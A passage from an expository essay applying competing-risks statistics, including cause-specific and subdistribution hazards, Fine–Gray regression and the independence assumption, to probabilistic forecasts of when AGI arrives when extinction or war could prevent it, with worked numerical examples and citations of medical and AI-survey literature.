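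Davidson's model has no preventing events, so its output is a naive curve. In the example with m = 100, AGI has a 33% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2100. Adding a prevention hazard of 0.3% a year lowers this to 30%. The prevention hazard has a larger effect on the chance that AGI never arrives. The ceiling, which is the chance that AGI ever arrives, is 54%. It would be 67% if the arrival hazard stayed at 1 in 164, but the arrival hazard keeps falling while the prevention hazard stays constant.

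None of these figures is a current estimate. Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems were and how quickly they were improving, though he acknowledged that some people regard this as the most important evidence. He warned that the near-term probabilities were too high because the AI systems of the time were so far from AGI. A forecaster in 2026 can use the rule for learning from years without AGI, but needs to set the hazard from what AI can do now.

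## Choosing between cause-specific and subdistribution hazards

The yearly risks in the previous section were cause-specific hazards. Medical papers on competing risks often report a different rate, the subdistribution hazard. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same futures, so a forecaster who takes a figure or a method from those papers needs to know which hazard it uses.

### Who counts as still at risk

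Both hazards measure how fast AGI arrives, but they divide the arrivals by different groups of futures. The cause-specific hazard divides by the futures in which no event has happened yet, while the subdistribution hazard includes every future without AGI so far, even those in which humanity is already extinct. *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* formally defines the subdistribution hazard's risk group at time t as everyone who has had no event by then, plus everyone who has already had a different event.

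Suppose 1,000 possible futures have constant hazards of 1% a year for AGI's arrival and 0.3% for an event that prevents it. After 50 years, AGI has arrived in 368 of them, a preventing event has come first in 110, and neither has happened in 522. AGI is then arriving in 5.2 more futures a year. Dividing 5.2 by the 522 futures where neither has happened gives the cause-specific hazard, 1.00%. Dividing it by all 632 futures without AGI, including the 110 where it was prevented, gives the subdistribution hazard, 0.83%.

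| Year | Event-free | Prevented | AGI has arrived | Cause-specific hazard | Subdistribution hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 25 | 723 | 64 | 213 | 1.00% | 0.92% |
| 50 | 522 | 110 | 368 | 1.00% | 0.83% |
| 75 | 377 | 144 | 479 | 1.00% | 0.72% |

The subdistribution hazard falls even though AI progress is no slower in year 75 than in year 0. It falls because futures in which AGI has been prevented stay in the group at risk and make up a growing share of it.

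The phrase "the chance of AGI next year, given that it has not arrived yet" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it describes the subdistribution hazard, because AGI has also not arrived in a world where humanity has gone extinct. Most people who use the phrase are picturing a world where people are still working on AGI, so their figure is a cause-specific hazard. A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by adding "and is still possible".

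### The identity between the two hazards

Write λ(t) for the cause-specific hazard of arrival, as before, and λ*(t) for the subdistribution hazard. At time t, AGI arrives at the rate S(t)λ(t), as a share of all futures. The share without AGI is 1 − F(t). Dividing one by the other gives

λ*(t) = λ(t) × S(t) / (1 − F(t))

In *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020) call the fraction S(t)/(1 − F(t)) the reduction factor. It is the share of futures without AGI in which AGI is still possible. In year 75 of the example it is 377/521, or 0.72.

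The reduction factor starts at one, so the two hazards are equal on the date of the forecast. It then falls, and falls faster if the preventing events come early. It can keep falling even after the prevention hazard reaches zero. In one of the earlier examples, the prevention hazard was 0.9% for 25 years and zero afterwards, while the arrival hazard rose from 1% to a steady 4%. The reduction factor is 0.78 at year 25 and 0.32 at year 75, because event-free futures keep leaving the group when AGI arrives and the prevented ones stay. The subdistribution hazard drops from 3.1% to 1.3% over those 50 years even though the arrival hazard in event-free futures stays at 4%, so a falling subdistribution hazard is not evidence that AI progress is slowing.

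What the subdistribution hazard offers in return is a simple route to the cumulative incidence:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ*(u) du)

In the example, the subdistribution hazard adds up to 0.652 over 75 years, and the formula gives the correct 47.9%. The cause-specific hazard adds up to 0.75, and the same formula gives the naive 52.8%. But a forecaster can't easily judge a subdistribution hazard, because its value depends on in how many futures a preventing event has already happened. A forecaster who entered one in the previous section's spreadsheet alongside a prevention hazard would subtract the preventing events twice.

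### How lower extinction risk raises the chance of AGI

Suppose that better pandemic defences and arms control halve the prevention hazard, from 0.3% to 0.15% a year, and that AI research carries on as before. The probability that AGI arrives by year 75 rises from 47.9% to 50.3%, and the median arrival date moves from 81 years away to 74. The cause-specific hazard of arrival stays at 1% a year, but the subdistribution hazard in year 75 rises from 0.72% to 0.85%.

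Anyone who saw only the new probability, or only the new subdistribution hazard, might conclude that AI progress had sped up. Slightly faster progress could indeed have produced the same probability:

| | Starting case | Prevention hazard halved | Faster AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard of arrival | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.074% |
| Cause-specific hazard of prevention | 0.30% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
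| Probability of arrival by year 75 | 47.9% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Preventing event came first by year 75 | 14.4% | 7.5% | 14.0% |
| Subdistribution hazard in year 75 | 0.72% | 0.85% | 0.77% |

Two forecasters could publish the same 50.3% even if their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of two. Readers would see this difference only if each forecaster reported the cause-specific hazards of both AGI and extinction.

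Lower extinction risk takes decades to have much effect on the probability of arrival. Halving the prevention hazard leaves the ten-year probability at 9.4%, changing only the second decimal place. A forecaster who sharply raises a ten-year forecast because the world has become safer has probably made a mistake, or has some other reason in mind.

Readers can make the same mistake in the other direction. If the arrival hazard doubles to 2%, the probability that a preventing event comes first within 75 years falls from 14.4% to 10.7%. The yearly risk from pandemics and wars is the same, but AGI arrives before them in more futures, so it would be wrong to infer that faster AI development makes them less likely. A catastrophe after AGI arrives doesn't count towards the 10.7%, so we can't tell from this fall whether humanity is safer overall.

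### How the Fine–Gray model works

Subdistribution hazards mostly appear in regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one or more predictors. A forecaster might have 5,000 simulated futures, each with its own growth rate of computing power, and want to know how the arrival of AGI varies with that growth rate.

The older approach is a Cox regression on the cause-specific hazard, in which the analyst treats preventing events as censoring. This is legitimate because the cause-specific hazard concerns only event-free futures, so a future should leave the group as soon as prevention happens. The analyst makes the error that earlier sections warned against only if they then convert that hazard alone into a probability.

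In *A Proportional Hazards Model for the Subdistribution of a Competing Risk* (1999), Jason Fine and Robert Gray proposed the alternative of modelling the cumulative incidence itself, because a cause-specific hazard does not translate directly into a probability of the event. A predictor can raise the hazard of arrival and still lower the probability of arrival if it raises the hazard of prevention by enough, as the race between rival states did in an earlier example.

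Their model assumes that a predictor x multiplies the subdistribution hazard by the same factor at every date:

λ*(t | x) = λ*₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here λ*₀(t) is the subdistribution hazard when x is zero, and it can have any shape over time. The coefficient β is what the analyst wants to estimate. The model implies

1 − F(t | x) = (1 − F₀(t))^exp(βx)

where F₀(t) is the cumulative incidence when x is zero.

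To estimate β, the analyst first finds the risk set for each arrival, which consists of every history without AGI just before that date, including those that have already ended in prevention. For any candidate β, the model gives the probability that the arrival would happen in the history where it did rather than in another member of the risk set. The analyst multiplies these probabilities together and picks the β that makes the product largest.

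Censored histories need extra care. When a run ends in extinction in year 8, nobody can tell whether the program would otherwise have stopped that run before year 20. Counting it as fully present in year 20 would give prevented runs too much weight compared with ordinary runs, some of which really did stop. Fine and Gray's solution is to count it as a fraction of a run:

weight at time t = C(t) / C(time of the preventing event)

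C(t) is the estimated probability that a run remains uncensored up to t, from a Kaplan–Meier calculation in which censoring is the event. Runs still going have a weight of one, and runs that have stopped have a weight of zero.

The ten simulated futures from the section on estimation illustrate the weights. In year 15, one of the seven runs still going stopped, so C falls to 6/7. The run that ended in prevention in year 8 therefore counts as 0.86 of a run in year 20, alongside the six still going. The subdistribution hazard in year 20 is 1/6.86, or 14.6%.

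| Year of arrival | Runs still going | Weighted prevented runs | Cause-specific hazard | Subdistribution hazard | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 1.00 | 12.5% | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 20 | 6 | 0.86 | 16.7% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| 30 | 4 | 1.86 | 25.0% | 17.1% | 43.3% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.24 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 60.8% |

Subtracting each subdistribution hazard from one and multiplying the results gives 39.2%. Subtracting that product from one gives 60.8%, the same as the Aalen–Johansen estimate. The same calculation with cause-specific hazards gives the naive estimate of 75.4%. If every run is complete, the subdistribution hazards need no weighting, and each prevented run counts as one run in the risk set.

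### What the coefficients mean

The subdistribution hazard ratio is exp(β). If it is above one, a higher value of the predictor goes with a higher probability of arrival by any given date, and if it is below one, with a lower probability. The sign of a coefficient from a cause-specific regression does not reliably show whether that probability is higher or lower.

The subdistribution hazard ratio gives the direction of an effect but not its size in percentage points. Suppose the ratio is 2 for futures with fast growth in computing power compared with slow growth. If the probability of AGI by 2040 is 20% with slow growth, it is 36% with fast growth, since 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the probability by 2070 is 50% with slow growth, it is 75% with fast growth. The increases are 16 and 25 percentage points, and neither doubles the slow-growth probability.

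The guarantee about direction holds only because the model does not allow the two curves to cross, and real curves may cross. In the earlier example, the arrival hazard was 5% in a race between states and 4% under caution, with prevention hazards of 3% and 0.5%. AGI is more likely to have arrived in the race than under caution for about the first 15 years, and less likely from then on. The subdistribution hazard ratio falls from 1.25 at the start to 0.45 by year 25. A Fine–Gray model with the race as its only predictor summarises this with one number, so it puts one curve above the other throughout. Bonneville, de Wreede and Putter (2024), in *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine–Gray models*, mention that this can be checked by plotting the model's curves against curves estimated separately for each group.

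Constant cause-specific hazard ratios don't generally produce constant subdistribution hazard ratios. In the 75-year example, halving the prevention hazard gives a subdistribution hazard ratio for arrival of 1.00 at the start and 1.17 at the end. So at least one of the two kinds of model is usually an approximation, and sometimes both are.

### The objection to the risk set

Critics object that the risk set for the subdistribution hazard includes histories that have already ended in extinction, where AGI can no longer arrive. Fine and Gray themselves called this risk set unnatural. In practice, it can make a predictor of extinction look like a predictor of AI progress.

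In *For causal analysis of competing risks*, a post on the statistics training site Statistical Horizons, Paul Allison demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated cases. The hazard of event A depended only on a variable X, and the hazard of event B only on a variable Z, which had a correlation of 0.5 with X. A cause-specific regression for event A gave Z a coefficient of −0.009, indistinguishable from the true value of zero. The Fine–Gray regression gave it −0.214, as if each extra unit of Z cut the hazard of event A by about a fifth.

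For AGI, the event of interest could be arrival, the competing event a war that permanently prevents it, and the covariate the level of tension between nuclear powers. Even if tension had no effect on AI research, a Fine–Gray model would give it a negative coefficient for arrival, because more of the tense futures end in war before AGI. The coefficient correctly indicates that AGI arrives less often when tension is high, and reducing tension would make arrival more likely, but it would be a mistake to conclude that tension slows research.

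In a comment on Allison's post, a reader describes a starker case, in which a treatment triples the hazards of both events, and reports a Fine–Gray hazard ratio of only about 1.2. If the hazards of arrival and prevention are 1% and 2% a year in ordinary futures, and 3% and 6% in dangerous ones, the subdistribution hazard ratio for AGI, of dangerous to ordinary futures, starts at 3 and drops below 1 after 21 years. This happens even though surviving laboratories in the dangerous futures are still three times as likely to build AGI in any given year.

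Defenders of the model reply that Fine and Gray built it to predict incidence, and Allison concedes that they never claimed it would identify causes. Putter and colleagues add that an analyst can get the same coefficient without treating any prevented history as at risk, by keeping only the event-free histories in the risk set and dividing each one's contribution by the reduction factor. In the ten-run example, each of the four runs still going in year 30 then counts as 1.46 runs without AGI. For a predictor with separate categories, such as fast or slow growth, this gives exactly the Fine–Gray estimate if the analyst estimates the reduction factor within each category. The odd risk set is therefore a way of calculating proportions, and using it doesn't require believing that an extinct civilisation might build AGI. This answers the charge that the estimate is invalid, but it doesn't address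 Allison's warning about how people interpret it.

Cause-specific regression can also mislead when a hidden factor affects both events. Allison repeated the simulation with such a factor, and the cause-specific coefficient of Z for event A moved to −0.067, which wrongly suggested an effect. The Fine–Gray coefficient was −0.185. If a forecaster's model omits a breakthrough in AI that raises both the chance of AGI and the chance of a catastrophe before it, either regression can mislead about causes. Allison recommends including such common factors as predictors in cause-specific models.

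### When the two regressions disagree

The two regressions often differ less in real data than in these simulations. Teixeira, Rodrigues and colleagues (2013), in *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, followed 449 dialysis patients in Porto until a first abdominal infection, with death, a transplant or a change of treatment as competing events. Infection was associated with older age in both models, with previous use of another form of dialysis only in the cause-specific model, and with being female only in the Fine–Gray model. Teixeira and colleagues attribute the result for women to a slightly lower chance of a transplant or a change of treatment, which left more women exposed to infection.

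That explanation rests on a small difference. The hazard ratio for women was 1.28 in the cause-specific analysis and 1.32 in the Fine–Gray analysis, and the second was barely statistically significant. Previous dialysis is the better example. On its own, it had a ratio of 1.45 for the cause-specific hazard and 1.28 for the subdistribution hazard.

According to *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, the two regressions largely agree when a predictor affects only one kind of event, but need closer study when it affects two events in opposite directions. In one group of transplant patients, gentler preparatory treatment reduced deaths from the treatment but allowed more cancers to return. The cause-specific hazard ratio for relapse was 1.62, and the subdistribution hazard ratio was higher, at 1.71, because gentler treatment also left more patients alive to relapse. Even when a predictor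 affects only one event, the regressions can disagree about the other. In Allison's simulation, Z affected event B but not event A, and the two coefficients were fairly close for B, at 0.488 and 0.433, but differed for A.

*Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026) simulated heart trials and found that the gap between the cause-specific and subdistribution hazard ratios grew with the rate of the competing event. So if extinction is very unlikely before a forecast's horizon, the choice of regression will make little difference to the results for AGI.

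### Probabilities that sum to more than one

A more serious fault is that if an analyst fits one Fine–Gray model for arrival and another for prevention, the two predicted probabilities can add up to more than 100%. *Fine-Gray subdistribution hazard models to simultaneously estimate the absolute risk* (Austin, Steyerberg and Putter, 2021) reports two such models for 9,479 heart attack patients in Ontario. One model predicted death from heart disease or related causes within five years, and the other predicted death from anything else. Both used the same 33 predictors. The total exceeded 100% for 4.9% of the patients.

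These patients had an average age of 85, compared with 67 for the others, and were much sicker. They were at high risk of both kinds of death, so the model for each kind gave them a high probability without allowing for the other kind. Combining the hazards from a cause-specific model for each kind of death gave no patient a total above 100%.

Austin and colleagues prove that the model's structure causes the problem. If a predictor affects both events and can take any value, two Fine–Gray models always give a total probability above 100% for some value of it. In their example, each event has a 45% probability for an average case, and the predictor's coefficient is 0.5 in both models. One standard deviation above the average, each probability is about 63%, for a total of 125%. The total is above 100% for 38% of the population. For AGI, the predictor might be the intensity of competition between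 states. The worst errors would then be in the most competitive futures, which may be the ones a forecaster cares about most.

In reply to a comment about this result, Allison thought that cause-specific Cox models could probably produce the same problem. They can if the analyst turns each hazard into its own naive curve, but not if the analyst calculates the event-free probability from both hazards.

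Bonneville and colleagues later examined why a second Fine–Gray model, for the competing event, is usually wrong even when the first is right. Suppose that every future eventually ends in AGI or prevention, and that AGI's long-run probability is 20% when a predictor is zero. If the predictor's coefficient is 0.5, that probability is 31% when the predictor is one. The probability of prevention must fall from 80% to 69%, so the first model already determines the predictor's long-run effect on prevention. An analyst who fits the second model separately ignores that constraint. In one of their worked examples, the true subdistribution hazard ratio for the second event changed so much over time that a single coefficient would describe it badly.

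As an exception, they find that two Fine–Gray models can both be correct if the follow-up is limited and the predictors stay within a limited range. Even then, fitting the models separately to a finite sample can give predicted risks that add up to more than 100%. Other researchers have developed methods that prevent this by estimating all the curves together and capping their total. Austin, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of the Absolute Risk of Cardiovascular Disease and Other Events*, repeated the warning for heart researchers, who often use the Fine–Gray model to predict risks for individual patients.

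Fine–Gray models can still predict well despite this fault. Bonneville and colleagues cite three comparisons on patient data in which the two approaches predicted about equally well. They suggest that the flexible baseline hazard in each model partly makes up for wrong assumptions about the predictors, and that the differences are small when follow-up is short. But not all of those comparisons checked the predictions for the competing event, and when the predicted probabilities add up to more than 1, at least one of them is too high.

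### Which hazard to use

Anyone building or debating an AGI forecast should use cause-specific hazards, for arrival and for each kind of event that would prevent it, because evidence usually bears on one of them at a time. For example, a chip shortage is a reason to lower the arrival hazard, and a new vaccine platform is a reason to lower the hazard from pandemics. If two people disagree about the probability of AGI by 2060, they can compare their hazards one by one to see whether they disagree about AI or about extinction. Reeve and Held similarly recommend that medical researchers use cause-specific hazards to study the causes of disease and subdistribution hazards to predict a patient's outcome.

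Cause-specific hazards are also easier to reuse at a later forecast date. In the example with hazards of 1% and 0.3%, suppose neither event happens for 25 years. The probability of AGI in the next 50 years is then 36.8%. Continuing with the old subdistribution hazards gives 33.8%, because they still allow for humanity having died out during the first 25 years, which the forecaster now knows did not happen. Putter and colleagues point out that the reduction factor would have to restart from one at each new forecast date.

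The subdistribution hazard is useful for relating the incidence of AGI directly to predictors across many histories, when the forecaster doesn't need to explain the relationship. A single Fine–Gray model for arrival, fitted to the 5,000 simulated futures, could summarise which settings go with a higher probability of AGI. Anyone with its baseline curve and coefficients could then calculate F for a new combination of settings, which Austin and colleagues consider an advantage over cause-specific models. Bonneville and colleagues regard this use as defensible when the other events are only a nuisance, but suggest that cause-specific models may be preferable even then. Extinction matters in its own right, so a forecaster who also wants to report its probability should model the cause-specific hazards of both events rather than fit a second Fine–Gray model.

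## Choosing which arrival probability answers the question

Two forecasters who agree on every hazard can still give different figures for "the chance of AGI by year t", because people use that phrase for three different probabilities. With constant hazards of 1% a year for arrival and 0.3% for preventing events, the figures after 75 years are:

| Probability | What it measures | At 75 years |
|---|---|---|
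| Cumulative incidence, F(t) | AGI arrives by t with no preventing event before it | 47.9% |
| Uninterrupted probability | AGI would arrive by t if preventing events could not occur | 52.8% |
| Probability given no prevention, F(t)/(1 − G(t)) | AGI has arrived by t, among futures in which no preventing event has come first by t | 56% |

The statistical names are easy to confuse. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) lists "marginal cumulative incidence" and "net risk" as names for the uninterrupted probability, and "cause-specific cumulative incidence" and "crude risk" as names for F(t). According to *Focus on an infrequently used quantity in the context of competing risks* (Cabarrou, Dalenc and colleagues, 2018), the probability given no prevention comes from Pepe and Mori, who called it the conditional probability.

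"Conditional" can also mean conditional on the event eventually happening. In *On the use of cause-specific failure and conditional failure probabilities*, Gaynor, Feuer and colleagues also study how soon a disease kills the patients who will eventually die of it. The equivalent for AGI is the probability that it arrives by t given that it ever arrives, which is 62.3% in this example. To calculate that figure, a forecaster must assume hazards for the indefinite future.

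### Why the probability given no prevention is the highest

The uninterrupted probability and the probability given no prevention both set extinction aside, so it may seem odd that they differ. The two independent clocks from the earlier proof explain why. The table sorts 10,000 futures by whether the prevention clock rings within 75 years:

| Prevention clock | AGI arrives first | Prevention comes first | Neither happens | Total |
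|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not ring | 4,213 | 0 | 3,772 | 7,985 |
| Rings | 578 | 1,437 | 0 | 2,015 |

Because the clocks are independent, AGI is as likely in the 7,985 futures where the prevention clock doesn't go off as it would be in all 10,000 if nothing could prevent it. The uninterrupted probability is therefore 4,213 out of 7,985, or 52.8%.

The probability given no prevention also counts the 578 futures in which the prevention clock rang too late to stop AGI. AGI arrived in all of them, so including them raises the share to 4,791 out of 8,563, or 56%. Futures in which AGI arrives early are less likely to be dropped because of prevention, so they are overrepresented among the futures that remain.

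This effect grows with the danger. The table keeps the arrival hazard at 1% a year and changes only the prevention hazard:

| Prevention hazard per year | Cumulative incidence at 75 years | Uninterrupted probability | Probability given no prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 0.3% | 48% | 53% | 56% |
| 1% | 39% | 53% | 64% |
| 3% | 24% | 53% | 83% |

At a 3% prevention hazard, a forecaster could truthfully report an 83% chance of AGI given no prevention, even though AGI arrives in fewer than a quarter of futures. This example shows why Cabarrou and colleagues recommend interpreting the conditional probability together with the cumulative incidence.

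### Matching the probability to the question

Cumulative incidence is the probability to use when asking whether AGI will arrive by a certain date. Someone betting on AGI by 2100 needs it because the bet fails if humanity dies out first, just as it does if research is too slow. A government weighing AGI against other possible developments this century also needs it because it has to consider every possible future.

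The uninterrupted probability suits questions about how hard AGI is to build. A research funder might want to know whether present methods are likely to be enough to build it within 30 years. A high risk of nuclear war lowers the cumulative incidence even if those methods would be enough.

The probability given no prevention suits plans that matter only if civilisation is intact. A pension fund choosing between two investment plans for 75 years from now can ignore futures in which everyone has died, because both plans are worthless in them. Those futures would affect a choice between a pension plan and a vaccine programme, because the vaccine might change the probability of extinction.

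The pension fund also has to consider catastrophes after AGI arrives, which are left out of the probability given no prevention. Suppose AGI kills everyone in one in five of the futures where it arrives within the 75 years. Then, of 1,000 futures, 383 have living people and AGI, and 377 have living people but no AGI. AGI therefore exists in 50.4% of the futures in which anyone can claim a pension, compared with the 56% that the standard formula gives.

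### An arms race can break the link with the naive curve

The naive curve equals the uninterrupted probability only if the time until AGI arrives and the time until something prevents it are independent. A cause that affects both times can make the curve differ from that probability.

Suppose that half of all futures contain an arms race between great powers, which speeds up AI research and makes a final war more likely. In the racing futures, the hazards of arrival and prevention are both 3% a year. In the calm futures, the hazard of arrival is 0.5% a year and the hazard of prevention is 0.1%. Within each half, the times to arrival and prevention are independent. If nothing could prevent AGI and the hazards of arrival stayed the same, it would arrive within 75 years in 89.5% of the racing futures and 31.3% of the calm ones. The uninterrupted probability is the average of the two, 60.4%.

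Suppose an analyst knows the first event in each future but not which futures contained a race. The naive curve from these records reaches only 49.7%, because war removes mainly racing futures, where AGI was close, and the method assigns them the same chance of AGI from then on as the remaining futures, which are mostly calm.

The error can also go the other way. If the dangerous futures are the ones with slow AI progress, the naive curve is too high:

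| At 75 years | Danger goes with fast AI progress | Danger goes with slow AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted probability | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Naive curve from pooled records | 49.7% | 74.9% |
| Cumulative incidence | 39.8% | 50.3% |

The naive curve is still above the cumulative incidence in both columns, as the earlier proof requires. But in the arms race case, the probability given no prevention is 55.1%, below the uninterrupted probability. So the order of the three figures at the start of this section also depends on independence.

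### Why data on first events cannot test independence

More records of first events would not reveal the analyst's mistake. Imagine a second set of futures with no arms races, in which the clocks are independent and each year's hazards match the pooled hazards of the first set. On every date, the two sets would have the same rate of arrivals and the same rate of preventing events, but the uninterrupted probability would be 60.4% in one set and 49.7% in the other.

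Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for any pattern of first events, some model with independent event times reproduces it exactly. He warned that researchers who assume independence therefore cannot confirm it by showing that their model fits the data.

The resulting error can be large. In one version of his worked example, with two linked causes of death and time in arbitrary units, the chance of dying from one cause by age 10 if the other did not exist is 63.2%. His formula for that chance, assuming the causes are independent, gives 86.5%.

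Recording the shared cause solves the problem if there is no other shared cause. In the arms race example, an analyst who knows which futures contained a race can draw a naive curve for each half and average the two, which gives the correct 60.4%. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* states this weaker requirement as independence among patients with the same recorded characteristics. It adds that when it is unreasonable to assume independence, the naive figures cannot be interpreted as probabilities.

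*Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the independence assumption "untestable and unjustifiable". For AGI, "unjustifiable" is too strong for some of the events that could prevent it. Independence is a reasonable assumption for an asteroid impact, because an asteroid's path has nothing to do with AI progress. It is much harder to defend for war or engineered pandemics, which may share causes with AI progress.

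Extra assumptions about recorded characteristics can sometimes make the link between the clocks measurable. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which this works for two common kinds of regression model. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) uses two characteristics, each assumed to affect only one clock. For a particular family of links, these assumptions make it possible to determine the link's strength. They also imply patterns in the first-event data, so the data can show that they are wrong, although nobody can verify them directly.

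To estimate the uninterrupted probability from observation, an AGI forecaster would need many histories with, say, different chip prices that affected only AI progress and different asteroid risks that affected only extinction, but there is only one real history. A simulation makes the task easier, because the forecaster can switch off the events that prevent AGI and run the model again. Arms races would still happen in the new runs, but none would end in extinction, so the share of runs that reached AGI would be the model's uninterrupted probability.

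### What it means to remove extinction

Removing extinction from a model takes one line of code, but it is hard to say what that change would correspond to in the world. Young and colleagues define the uninterrupted probability as the risk we would observe if we had "somehow eliminated competing events". They then ask what must be true for us to learn it from data.

On their definition, extinction is not censoring if the question is whether AGI will actually arrive. But if the question is whether AGI would have arrived without the extinction, nobody knows the answer, so extinction is a form of censoring. The naive curve treats extinction this way, and is therefore a reasonable attempt to estimate the uninterrupted probability.

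Three conditions must hold for that attempt to succeed. Applied to AGI, they are:

- Among futures with the same recorded past, those about to suffer a preventing event would otherwise have had the same prospects of AGI as the rest. An unrecorded arms race breaks this condition.
- Every kind of past must leave some chance of escape. If a certain kind of crisis always ends in extinction, no surviving futures show what would have followed.
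- The means of removing preventing events must be clear enough that the surviving futures show what would happen if someone used it.

Young and colleagues regard the last condition as especially troublesome when the event to be removed is death. It is at least as troublesome for extinction, because different ways of averting extinction would affect AI differently. In the example with hazards of 1% and 0.3%, suppose that perfect vaccines and asteroid defences removed every preventing event without affecting AI research. AGI would then have a 52.8% chance of arriving within 75 years. If a world government instead removed the same dangers by ending rivalry between states, and this halved the arrival hazard, the chance would be 31.3%, which is lower than the 47.9% chance with the dangers still present.

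The choice of probability also affects how we judge a policy. Young and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which 125 men with prostate cancer received high-dose oestrogen and 127 received a placebo. In the oestrogen group, 26 men died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes, compared with 35 and 54 in the placebo group. Allowing for other deaths as they occurred, the five-year risk of dying from prostate cancer with oestrogen was 0.76 to 0.78 times the risk with placebo, depending on the method. If there had been no other deaths, it would have been 0.91 to 0.98 times.

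The confidence intervals were wide and all included no effect. But the estimates suggest that oestrogen may have appeared to protect men from prostate cancer partly because it killed some of them in other ways first. The researchers describe the extreme case of a drug that kills every patient immediately, which would reduce deaths from prostate cancer to zero.

Similarly, a policy might lower the cumulative incidence of AGI by slowing research or by causing a catastrophe before AGI. Young and colleagues recommend also reporting the effect on the competing event, which would show whether the policy makes catastrophe more likely. For AGI, this means reporting G(t) with and without the policy, which doesn't require imagining a world where catastrophe can't happen.

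### The case for the uninterrupted figure

The main argument for reporting the uninterrupted probability is that it isolates a judgement about technology. An AI researcher may know a lot about how far present systems are from AGI and nothing about pandemics. If asked for a cumulative incidence, that researcher has to include a guess about extinction. It is better to ask the researcher what would happen without extinction and get the prevention hazard from someone who studies it. If the two hazards are independent, the forecaster can combine them in the spreadsheet described earlier.

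The uninterrupted probability also makes forecasts easier to compare. In an example from the previous section, two forecasters both gave AGI a 50.3% chance within 75 years, one because of a lower extinction risk and the other because of faster AI progress. Their uninterrupted probabilities are 52.8% and 55.3%, which shows their disagreement about AI progress.

### The case against it

Critics object that the uninterrupted probability describes a world that nobody will live in. *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multi-state models* (2010) is a blog post about a paper of almost the same title by Andersen and Keiding, who proposed three principles for deciding whether a statistical quantity is meaningful in practice. One, "Stick to this world", rules out survival curves for a world without the competing risks. The other two forbid conditioning on the future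 and treating people as at risk after they have died.

The probability given no prevention is open to criticism too. The post finds that a recently proposed version has trouble with the rule about the dead. It also seems to break the rule about the future, since nobody can know today which futures will avoid prevention until 2100. That matters less for planning, because the pension fund can prepare for the futures in which people are alive without knowing whether it is in one of them.

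Recent work on treatment effects makes the objection more forcefully. Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2026), in *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics*, say a world without competing events is hard to imagine and usually irrelevant to doctors. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* says it is unclear what intervention, if any, would eliminate the competing event.

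For AGI forecasts, vagueness may be the bigger problem in practice. "Without disruption" might exclude only extinction and permanent collapse, or also wars, bans and recessions that merely delay AGI. Suppose such delays reduce the average arrival hazard from 1.25% a year to 1%. Removing only the events that prevent AGI gives a 52.8% chance of AGI within 75 years, while removing the delays too gives 60.8%. This eight-point difference is larger than the five-point gap between the uninterrupted probability and the cumulative incidence.

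The uninterrupted probability is a useful input to a forecast if the forecaster says exactly which events it excludes and how, but it is a poor substitute for the cumulative incidence when people want to know what will happen. The next section covers which of the three probabilities published forecasts give.

### Alternatives that stay closer to this world

Forecasters could also isolate the judgement about AI by reporting the arrival hazard instead, without imagining a world free of extinction. But Young and colleagues warn that differences between hazards generally do not show a policy's effect, because the policy also changes which cases remain.

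In the earlier example, half of all futures had an arrival hazard of 10% a year and the other half 0.5%. If a policy doubles both hazards, the average hazard after 25 years among futures where AGI has not yet arrived is 1.16%, compared with 1.31% without the policy. The policy appears to have slowed AI progress because AGI has already arrived in nearly all the fast futures, which removes them from the average. Hazards are still the right inputs for building the curve, but a policy's effect should be judged from the resulting probabilities.

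Kawahara and colleagues discuss another option, the separable effect, for treatments that act on the two events by different routes. They imagine splitting the treatment into two parts, one affecting only the event of interest and the other only the competing event, and changing one part at a time. Competing events still happen, so the comparison is between possible versions of the treatment. The result can differ, even in sign, from the effect in a world without competing events.

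For AGI, the treatment could be export controls on computer chips. Suppose they lower the arrival hazard from 1% to 0.8% a year, but raise the prevention hazard from 0.3% to 0.6% by making war more likely. The probability of AGI within 75 years falls from 47.9% to 37.1%. If diplomats could redesign the controls to slow AI without adding to the risk of war, the probability would be 40.9%. About seven percentage points of the fall therefore come from slower research and almost four from the extra risk of war.

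This split makes sense only if the two parts can be separated. If slowing a rival's AI research itself provokes the war, no redesign of the controls could produce the 40.9% world. The forecaster would then be describing another hypothetical world that nobody knows how to bring about.

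## What published AGI forecasts state and how much correction they need

Published forecasts rarely specify which arrival probability they report, so readers must infer it from the question forecasters answered. It helps to check whether forecasters had to assume that nothing would go badly wrong, and how their answers account for the possibility that AGI never arrives.

### A survey that assumes science continues

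*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The previous round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, had put the 50% date at 2060.

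Survey respondents were told to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The 50% is therefore conditional on there being no major delays, as well as no extinction. To estimate the overall chance of AGI by 2047, a forecaster has to allow for wars that would interrupt or end science.

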